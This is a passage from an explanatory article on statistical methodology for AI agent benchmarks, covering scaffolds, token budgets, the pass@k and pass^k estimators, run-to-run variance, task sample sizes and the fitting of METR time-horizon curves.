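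A much larger scaffold effect appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a suite of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the suite, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. Comparing the 99.9% with an older model's standard score would credit GPT-6 Astra with 37 points that came from the scaffold.

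The length of attempts may explain part of the contrast with *ShellBench*, where the median attempt took 1.3 to 2.9 minutes, depending on the scaffold. An agent that finishes so quickly has little history to manage, so better memory can't help it much. If length is part of the explanation, the scaffold should matter more as benchmarks move to longer tasks.

### Reasoning effort and tokens

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. Eleven of the 12 models in *ShellBench* scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest, by between 0.4 and 19.1 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4.1 points lower. The effect is large enough to change which of two models scores higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 48.9% at high effort, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.3% at low effort. When both ran at high effort, Opus led by 4 points. *ShellBench* treats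 effort levels as comparable only within one model, so two models at the same level may not have the same budget.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of the token budget. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, counting input, output and reasoning tokens together. When the history grew too long, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier steps. The researchers then compared success at the usual and higher budgets.

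| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

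Gains on the two software suites were small partly because the budgets were already large. Terminal-Bench's limit rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models, with a standard deviation (11.0 points) almost as large as the gain.

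On 71 cybersecurity tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, all ten models tested were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens. A score from a smaller budget is therefore a lower bound on what those agents can do.

### Seeing the score and trying again

Every agent in the main experiment could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was correct. In one condition, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one.

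On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 9.3 points when agents had no feedback. With feedback, it raised the rate by 25.2 points, roughly doubling it. Feedback had a smaller but still significant effect on SWE-bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success.

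Whether feedback makes a test unrealistic depends on the work. A programmer can often run tests and learn that a solution is wrong, so an agent that does the same has no unusual advantage. But a doctor or a historian can be told "incorrect, try again" only if the answer is already known. Counting a task as completed if any submission is correct is generous even without feedback, because the agent never has to choose one answer. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

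An evaluator can also divide the same budget into several independent attempts. At the full token limit, one long attempt succeeded on 41.7% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, while at least one of ten shorter attempts succeeded on 60.6%. On FrontierMath, dividing the budget raised success only from 62.5% to 65.3%, because each shorter attempt had fewer tokens in which to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget, and three of the newest did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt. A report that gives only the total number of tokens therefore omits how they were divided, which can matter as much as the total.

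### Success against hours of work

The effect of longer attempts is clearest in ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, where agents worked for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. During the run, an agent could submit its work to a hidden judge, receive a score or comments, and carry on. Five models made three attempts at each task. The company's researchers plotted the best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 100, against the hours elapsed, and fitted this curve to the average:

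*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*max is the score that the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time at which the score reaches half of *S*max, and *β* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose *S*max is 60, *t*mid is 3 hours and *β* is 1. The agent then scores 30 after 3 hours, 40 after 6, 48 after 12 and 53 after 24. Each doubling of the time adds fewer points than the last, but an evaluator who moved from 3-hour to 12-hour attempts would still report a score 1.6 times as high for the same agent.

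The curve fits the averages closely, with an *R*² of at least 0.997 for every model. The method makes those averages smoother, because the best score so far can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks hides the long plateaus and sudden jumps of individual runs. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39, so the data support the general shape more than this formula. The forecasting test is better evidence. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below one point, although that is less than one doubling of the time.

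*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' "learning speed" has doubled about every three months among leading models released since September 2025. Learning speed here means how quickly scores rise within an attempt, not the share of tasks completed. The models ran in different scaffolds, OpenAI's in Codex and the others in Claude Code, so the differences between them aren't due to the models alone.

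### Separating better models from larger attempts

Budgets have grown along with the models. The usual FrontierMath budget of 1 million tokens is ten times the 100,000 of an earlier setup, as McFadyen and colleagues note. If an evaluator gives each new model a larger budget, the success rate "per attempt" rises partly because an attempt has become a bigger thing. Consider two models with these invented success rates:

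| | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 25% |
| Newer model | 30% | 50% |

A chart that compares the older model at 1 million tokens with the newer one at 10 million shows a rise from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5. At equal budgets, the factor is 1.5 with 1 million tokens (20% to 30%) and 2 with 10 million (25% to 50%). No single way of dividing the 30-point rise between model and budget is correct, because the newer model makes better use of the extra tokens. It adds 10 points at the small budget and 25 at the large one.

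Real models show a similar pattern. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger ones. The newer models' advantage came mainly from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. They also used fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve, but only on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide range.

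An evaluator can measure success rates at several token budgets from one set of attempts by running each attempt up to a large limit and recording how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. Suppose four of five attempts succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The success rate is then 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, which may be wrong if it knows the limit and paces itself.

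Giving an older and a newer model the same budget makes the comparison less like what users experience, since they run each model with the settings its developer recommends. A small shared budget also hides improvement in the ability to keep making progress in a long attempt. A large one is expensive, and the older model may use most of it repeating itself.

Attempts that use the same number of tokens can also differ in cost. At the list prices in *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, except for cached input, which costs ten times as much. An average attempt cost an estimated $1.10 with Astra, which succeeded 62.5% of the time, and $0.19 with Sol, which succeeded 61.4% of the time. A user could run Sol five times for less than the price of one Astra attempt, and that would be the better purchase if there were a cheap way to recognize a successful result.

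Comparing models at equal cost shows a buyer which one completes the most tasks for the money, but it makes the trend depend on prices. If a developer halves the price of a model, the same money buys twice as many tokens, and success at a fixed cost can rise even though the model hasn't changed. A forecaster who wants to know how fast models are improving also needs to compare them at equal numbers of tokens.

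## Estimating the success rate from repeated attempts

Once the tasks, checker, scaffold and budget are fixed, an evaluation produces a table of passes and failures, usually with several attempts at each task. How best to summarize the table depends on whether the user gets one try, can retry, or needs the agent to succeed every time. Evaluators will underestimate the summary's margin of error if they treat repeated attempts at one task as attempts at different tasks.

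### Three estimators and the decisions they serve

Suppose an agent makes *n* independent attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed. Let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*.

| Measure | What it estimates for a task | Estimator | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One attempt succeeds | *c*/*n* | The user gets one try |
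| pass@*k* | At least one of *k* attempts succeeds | 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) | The user can retry and has a reliable check |
| pass^*k* | All *k* attempts succeed | C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) | The work must succeed every time |

The evaluator calculates the measure for each task and then averages over the tasks. The formulas come from counting the possible groups of *k* attempts among the *n* attempts. There are C(*n*, *k*) such groups, of which C(*n*−*c*, *k*) contain only failures and C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes. The estimators work only when *k* is no larger than *n*, so three attempts per task aren't enough to estimate pass@5.

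For someone who hands over a task and uses whatever comes back, pass@1 is the right measure. pass@*k* is appropriate when a user can easily recognize a success, for example by running a good set of tests on code. It also suits some security questions, because an attacker may need to break in only once. Without a reliable check, pass@*k* overstates the success rate a user would get, because the user may pick a failed attempt.

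pass^*k* suits a job that an agent repeats without supervision. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on a flight-rebooking task. At least one of three attempts succeeds about 97% of the time, but all three succeed only 34.3% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that inconsistent approvals and denials make users lose trust in an agent.

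Demonstrating very high reliability takes many attempts. An agent with a 99% success rate on a task has a 5% chance of failing at least once in five attempts. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is at least 99%, an evaluator would need 299 successes in a row. METR doesn't publish time horizons at 99% reliability partly because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

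### A worked example

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 72 tasks that involve adding rules to projects in the game engine Godot. In one task, the agent has to rebuild a character's movement so that the character climbs steps up to a certain height from any direction. The agent can preview a scene in which the character approaches a step from one side. The evaluator also tests an approach from the other side, with a wall farther along. The scoring uses no language model, and replaying the same submission gives the same verdict, so differences between attempts come from the agent's work rather than inconsistent scoring.

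The model Qwen-3.8-Max made three attempts at each task. Its pass@1 was 45.37%, its pass@3 was 62.50%, and its pass^3, which the paper calls worst@3, was 27.78%. These three figures are enough to work out how many tasks it solved once, twice, always or never:

- 62.50% of 72 is 45, so it solved 45 tasks at least once and 27 never.
- 27.78% of 72 is 20, so it solved 20 tasks every time.
- 45.37% of 216 attempts is 98 successes, of which those 20 tasks account for 60.
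- The other 25 tasks share 38 successes, with one or two each, so it solved 12 of them once and 13 twice.

The counts also give pass@2. If one of three attempts succeeded, two of the three possible pairs contain the success, so the task contributes 2/3. If two or three attempts succeeded, every pair contains a success, so the task contributes 1. Pass@2 is therefore (12 × 2/3 + 13 + 20)/72 = 41/72, or 56.9%. A second attempt adds 11.6 percentage points, and a third adds 5.6.

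If every task had the same 45.37% chance of success, the results would look very different:

| Successes in three attempts | Tasks observed | Tasks expected at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 29 |
| 2 | 13 | 24 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 |

If every task were equally difficult for the agent, its pass@3 would be 83.7% and its pass^3 would be 9.3%. The agent actually gains much less from retrying and is much more consistent. Its 45% average combines tasks it almost always solves with tasks it almost never solves, and relatively few fall in between.

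Three attempts are too few to classify a particular task reliably. An agent with a 20% chance on a task fails three times in a row about half the time, so some of the 27 unsolved tasks are probably hard for Qwen-3.8-Max but not impossible.

The 9.3% is roughly the chance that the agent completes three different tasks picked at random, with one attempt at each, whereas pass^3 is the chance that it completes the same task three times. A company whose agent handles a varied stream of requests should therefore raise pass@1 to the power of *k* rather than use pass^*k*.

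Another shortcut is to calculate (*c*/*n*)^*k* for each task and average the results, which is how *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* defines pass^*k*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this estimate is too high on average because it can count the same successful attempt more than once. For Qwen-3.8-Max, this shortcut would give a pass^3 of 33.7% instead of 27.8%. The error shrinks as the number of attempts per task grows.

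### Why some tasks always succeed and others never do

GPT-5 shows a similar pattern on METR's tasks. Its 50% time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near that length. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six attempts per task would produce mixed results on 97% of them. METR describes a two-hour time horizon as somewhere between being able to do exactly half of all two-hour tasks and having a 50% chance of success on each one.

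Repeated failures often have the same cause. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking work, with eight attempts at each task. One task was to divide $40,000 among partners. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol divided it correctly all eight times, Grok 4.7 did so once, and Gemini 4 Argon never did. All 15 failures produced the same wrong payments, which were consistent with leaving out $275 owed to the partnership. An agent that misunderstands a task in the same way each time is unlikely to benefit from another attempt.

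A small, accidental difference can make an agent fail a task on one attempt and complete it on another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts at a software problem in which the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. The wording then diverged slightly, and the model searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other. After searching the file, it put new code in the wrong place and failed. The directory search led it to the correct place, and it succeeded.

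The share of tasks that an agent solves in some runs but not others varies widely. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort solved 42 of 50 computer tasks in all five runs, two in four of the five, and six in none. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88%, so retrying raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, found far more variation. The cybersecurity tests, run by government AI institutes from several countries, included 79 tasks from a suite called Intercode. With ten attempts per task, one model had mixed results on 49% of the tasks and another on 57%. These shares aren't directly comparable with those from three or five attempts, because each extra attempt makes a mixed result more likely. But the extra attempts alone probably don't explain such a large difference from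 *cua-speedrun*.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Two agents can have the same pass@1 and differ in consistency. On *GameLogicBench*, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both had a pass@1 of 34.72%. GLM-5.2 solved 22.2% of the tasks in all three attempts (pass^3), compared with 15.3% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 solved slightly more tasks at least once. The gap in pass^3 is only five tasks, so it may be due to chance.

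*Bank-World* has a clearer example. In 25 of its tasks, the agent works with a simulated bank employee who supplies information, approves actions and changes instructions. A different model came first on each measure:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

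Grok 4.7 completed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time, while GPT-6.1 Sol completed 14 at least once and five every time. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged part of the work, including its own. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the same attempts and agreed with 98.6% of the verdicts about full success, so the choice of judge probably matters little here. The small number of tasks is a bigger problem, and Rupawalla calls the differences in average performance on these tasks inconclusive.

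The choice of measure also affects what counts as progress. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. The training raised pass@1 by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points across five business settings. At five attempts, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and at 20 attempts it had almost disappeared. This suggests that the training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

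A developer could also create apparent progress by comparing a new model's pass@3 with an old model's pass@1. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, reports pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 side by side. Its pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as its pass^3 scores.

### Variation from one run to the next

Many published scores come from a single run, in which the agent attempts each task once. To measure how much such scores vary, Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They did this for each of the 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is), for a total of 60,000 attempts.

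The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, but its individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who compared the worst run with the best would report a five-point improvement even though the agent had not changed.

The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. At that level, an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement reliably and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. One run is enough to detect a ten-point improvement. These numbers apply to comparisons on the same 500 tasks and would be larger for a smaller suite.

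The number of tasks in a suite affects how much scores vary between runs. If *p* is the agent's true success probability on a task, the variance of one attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If *w* is the average of this variance over *M* tasks, the standard deviation between single runs is √(*w*/*M*). The median in the SWE-bench experiment implies a *w* of about 0.11. Qwen-3.8-Max's results on *GameLogicBench* give almost the same value, 0.12, but with only 72 tasks this produces a standard deviation of 4.0 points, close to the 4.2 that Che and colleagues observed.

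Runs still differed when the temperature was set to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely next token. This was partly because of rounding and the way servers process several requests together. Setting the temperature to zero also changed the success rate the researchers were measuring. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

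### Variation between tasks

More runs show precisely how an agent performs on the tasks in a suite. Most readers want to know how it would perform on similar tasks that aren't in the suite, and this depends on which tasks the builders happened to include. If the tasks are a random sample from some wider kind of work, the variance of the average score is

(*τ*² + *w*/*n*)/*M*

Here *τ*² is the variance of the true success probability across tasks, *n* is the number of attempts per task, and *M* is the number of tasks. More attempts per task reduce only the term containing *w*, while more tasks reduce both terms.

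An evaluator can estimate the standard error without knowing *τ*² or *w*. The method is to calculate each task's own success rate, *pᵢ*, and treat each task as one observation:

SE = √( Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² / (*M*(*M* − 1)) )

where *p̄* is the average over all tasks. Statisticians call this a standard error clustered by task. For Qwen-3.8-Max it is 4.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 55%. Treating all 216 attempts as independent would give 3.4 points, which is too small. If the question is only about these 72 tasks, the standard error is 2.3 points, because the choice of tasks no longer adds any uncertainty.

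Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent makes the standard error too small, and the error gets worse as the number of attempts per task grows. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5, almost three times too small. *Bank-World* avoids this error by resampling whole tasks, each with all eight of its attempts. On its 25 tasks without a simulated employee, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 55% of 200 attempts, with a 95% interval from 39.5% to 70.0%. Treating the attempts as independent would have given an interval from about 48% to 62%.

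### When more tasks help more than more attempts

For the same total number of attempts, it is always more precise to spread them over more tasks, provided the extra tasks are of the same kind. Using the variances estimated from Qwen-3.8-Max's results, different designs would have these standard errors:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 72 | 5.9 |
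| 72 | 3 | 216 | 4.9 |
| 72 | 10 | 720 | 4.5 |
| 144 | 1 | 144 | 4.2 |
| 216 | 1 | 216 | 3.4 |

Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error on 72 tasks would still be 4.3 points, so a single attempt at each of 144 tasks gives a more precise estimate. In the joint testing exercise, researchers made ten attempts per task, and the uncertainty fell over the first five and then leveled off. Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. His formula implies that five attempts per task reduce the standard error by 32% compared with one attempt, and ten reduce it by only 37%.

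More attempts are still worthwhile when new tasks are expensive. The most precise design for a given cost uses about √(*R* × *w*/*τ*²) attempts per task, where *R* is the cost of adding a task divided by the cost of one attempt. With the Qwen-3.8-Max figures, this comes to about nine attempts per task if building a task costs as much as 100 attempts. Evaluators also need repeated attempts to estimate pass@*k* or pass^*k*, or to compare agents on a suite they can't enlarge.

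Tasks that resemble each other add less information than their number suggests. An agent that can't use a certain tool will probably fail every task that requires it. Miller recommends adding up the deviations within each family of similar tasks before squaring them:

SE = (1/*M*) × √( Σ over families of (Σ over tasks in the family of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*))² )

His examples are question-answering tests, where this adjustment made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large. If the 78 families in METR's HCAST suite were equal in size and results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, its 189 tasks would give about as precise an estimate as 110 unrelated tasks.

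None of these formulas corrects for a biased choice of tasks. If a suite leaves out messy or ambiguous work, more tasks of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of performance on tidy work.

### How many tasks separate 20% from 40%

An increase from 20% to 40% is one doubling of the success rate. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With one attempt per task and a separate set of tasks for each agent, Miller's sample-size formula gives

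*M* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 79 tasks per agent

Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluation results, can do this type of calculation. Giving both agents the same tasks and analyzing the difference between them on each task reduces the number, because a task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other. The table below assumes that the agents' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 and that variation is split between and within tasks as it is in Qwen-3.8-Max's results.

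| Attempts per task | Separate tasks for each agent | Same tasks for both agents | Attempts per agent on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 55 | 34 | 102 |
| 5 | 50 | 29 | 145 |
| 10 | 46 | 26 | 260 |

Under these assumptions, about 60 shared tasks with one attempt each, or 35 with three, would be enough. The formula's approximation is rough with fewer than about 30 tasks, and families of similar tasks increase the number needed, so a careful evaluator would use more tasks than this.

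A suite of about 100 tasks can thus detect a doubling from 20% to 40%, but not the small changes between many releases. Confirming the rise from 18.2% to 20.6% between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on *OSWorld 2.0* would take more than 4,000 tasks, with separate tasks and one attempt at each. Doublings from a low starting rate also take more tasks to detect. Under the same conditions, a doubling from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 tasks per agent, while one from 40% to 80% takes only 20. Early doublings on a hard new suite are therefore the least certain part of a trend.

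## Choosing a scale on which a doubling has a meaning

An agent's success rate doubles when it rises from 10% to 20%, and also when it rises from 40% to 80%. These improvements are very different to someone who uses the agent, because the first cuts failures from 90 to 80 in every 100 tasks and the second cuts them from 60 to 20. Whether the two count as equal progress depends on the scale. People who track agents use four scales: the success rate, the failure rate, the odds and the time horizon.

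### Success rates, failure rates and odds

The odds of success are the success probability divided by the failure probability, *p*/(1 − *p*). An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1.

| Scale | From 10% to 20% | From 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Doubles | Doubles |
| Failure rate | Falls by a ninth (90% to 80%) | Falls by two-thirds (60% to 20%) |
| Odds of success | 2.25 times as high (1 to 9 becomes 1 to 4) | 6 times as high (2 to 3 becomes 4 to 1) |

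The failure rate suits a user who has to redo whatever the agent gets wrong. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% is a small change, but it halves that work. When success is rare, the failure rate understates progress. Raising the success rate from 2% to 4% reduces failures by only about 2%, but it gives twice as many successes to a user who can recognize them with little effort.

Doubling the odds of success nearly doubles the success rate when success is rare, and nearly halves the failure rate when failure is rare. It takes an agent from 1% to almost 2%, from 50% to 67%, and from 99% to 99.5%. Odds also have no maximum, whereas a success rate of 2% can double only five times without exceeding 100%. The odds double about twelve times as the success rate rises from 2% to 99%.

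Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, called the *log-odds*. It is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%, so rates equally far above and below 50% have log-odds of equal size and opposite sign.

All three scales describe performance on one particular suite. Odds of 4 to 1 are far more impressive on tasks that take a person a week than on tasks that take two minutes. The time horizon is expressed as how long a task takes a person, which has a meaning outside the suite. To estimate it, researchers have to time people on the tasks and then fit a curve.

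### Timing people on the tasks

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computer environment as the agents. METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other people. For the very short SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees with a web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement.

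The human time of a task is the *geometric mean* of the times from successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. A single very slow person therefore has less influence on the geometric mean. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts agents' results better than the ordinary average does.

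METR doesn't count failed attempts toward the human time. In the data for its first suite, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Some of those who failed lacked the right expertise. Others gave up for no clear reason, and the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or move on to a task where they expected to earn more. METR leaves these attempts out because an agent wouldn't fail for the same reasons.

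Using only successful attempts to time tasks makes some hard tasks look too short. If five people try a task and only the quickest finishes, that person's time is recorded as the task's length. Kwa and colleagues expect the error to be largest for long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time. They calculated a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the people themselves, which they consider artificially low. People were paid for up to eight hours per task.

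If nobody succeeds, or nobody has tried, a researcher estimates how long the task would take a person from test runs and similar tasks, sometimes with an expert's help. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, report in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite have such estimates. These estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best agents. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

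Estimates of how long a task takes can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* cites a task with an easy and a hard version. METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

### Fitting the curve

METR then has two numbers for each task, its human time and the share of the agent's attempts that succeeded. It fits this curve separately for each agent:

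log-odds of success = *β* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the human time of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are 0 and the success rate is 50%. Doubling the human time lowers the log-odds by *β*, and halving it raises them by the same amount. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, the success rate forms an S-shaped logistic curve.

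A computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task instead of 16 times as much.

The method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of exam questions. Test designers normally estimate difficulty from test-takers' answers, but METR bases it on how long each task takes humans, so it can express an agent's ability in minutes.

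The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. At 80% the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386, which gives

80% horizon = *h* / 2^(1.386/*β*)

On its first suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio between them is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so *β* is 1.386/3.42 ≈ 0.405. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, which makes the slope of the same curve about 0.58.)

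An 80% horizon is therefore just the 80% point of the same logistic curve that gives the 50% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, described it as the result of a separate fit, but a reply from METR's side corrected this. Kwa and colleagues report nearly identical doubling times for the two horizons, 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. If the slope stays about the same from agent to agent, the two horizons have to grow at the same pace, so the agreement shows mainly that the slope had no strong trend.

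Failures on very easy tasks also strongly affect the slope. The logistic curve implies that a capable agent almost never fails a task of a few seconds, but real agents occasionally do, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an example using Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the curve became steeper. The agent's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the steeper curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

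The slope for Opus 4.5 is uncertain. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting method made every agent's curve slightly too shallow. The figures of 289 and 27 minutes date from before the correction, so the true *β* is probably a little above 0.405. The 50% horizon is even less certain, because the upper end of its confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate.

### From horizon doublings to success rates

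If the horizon doubles and the slope stays the same, log₂ *h* rises by 1, so the log-odds on every task rise by *β*. The odds are then multiplied by *e*^*β*. With the slope for Opus 4.5 this is *e*^0.405, or about 1.5. The number of horizon doublings that a given improvement requires is

*n* = ln(new odds / old odds) / *β*

For tasks of one fixed length, the two improvements at the start of this section work out as follows:

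- From 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, which takes ln 2.25 / 0.405 ≈ 2.0 horizon doublings. The horizon becomes four times as long.
- From 40% to 80%, the odds rise by a factor of 6, which takes ln 6 / 0.405 ≈ 4.4 doublings. The horizon becomes about 21 times as long.

If the horizon doubles every seven months, the first improvement would take 14 months and the second 31. A forecaster who assumed that success rates double at a steady pace would expect both to take the same time.

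These numbers depend on the slope, *β*. In the data from Kwa and colleagues, the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a *β* between 0.69 and 0.54. With those slopes, raising the success rate from 10% to 20% takes 1.2 to 1.5 doublings of the horizon, and raising it from 40% to 80% takes 2.6 to 3.3. If the 50% horizon is exactly four times the 80% horizon, doubling the horizon also doubles the odds of success.

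If an agent's horizon doubles at a steady rate, its average score rises by a roughly steady number of points on a suite whose task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, until the suite saturates. Suppose the tasks range from 1 minute to 17 hours, or ten doublings. An agent that completed every task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones would gain 10 percentage points each time its horizon doubled. It would need one doubling to go from 10% to 20% and four to go from 40% to 80%. Opus 4.5's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and with that slope the gain is about 8 points per doubling in the middle of the range and less near the ends.

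*How to game the METR plot* argues that the horizon may add little information beyond an agent's accuracy on the benchmark. This is almost literally true when all agents attempt the same tasks and the fit gives them one shared slope. Once that slope is fixed, the best-fitting horizon depends only on the agent's weighted average success rate. The human times add a conversion from percentage points to minutes of work, and the horizon is only as good as that conversion. The post also points out that METR's data had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best agents' horizons in 2025.

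When each agent has its own slope, an agent with twice the 50% horizon of the previous one can still do worse on short tasks if its curve is shallower. A report of a doubling should therefore state the success level or give both horizons.

### A constant rate of failure

Another curve leads to quite different conversions. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalyzed METR's results with a model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate is then

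*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. The model has the same form as the step-by-step one in Sinha and colleagues, but uses minutes of human time instead of steps. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task that requires both.

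Doubling the horizon turns *p* into its square root, so raising the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ takes log₂(ln *p*₁ / ln *p*₂) doublings. One doubling takes an agent from 10% to 32%, so reaching 20% takes only 0.52 doublings. An agent at 40% reaches 63% after one doubling and needs 2.04 doublings to reach 80%.

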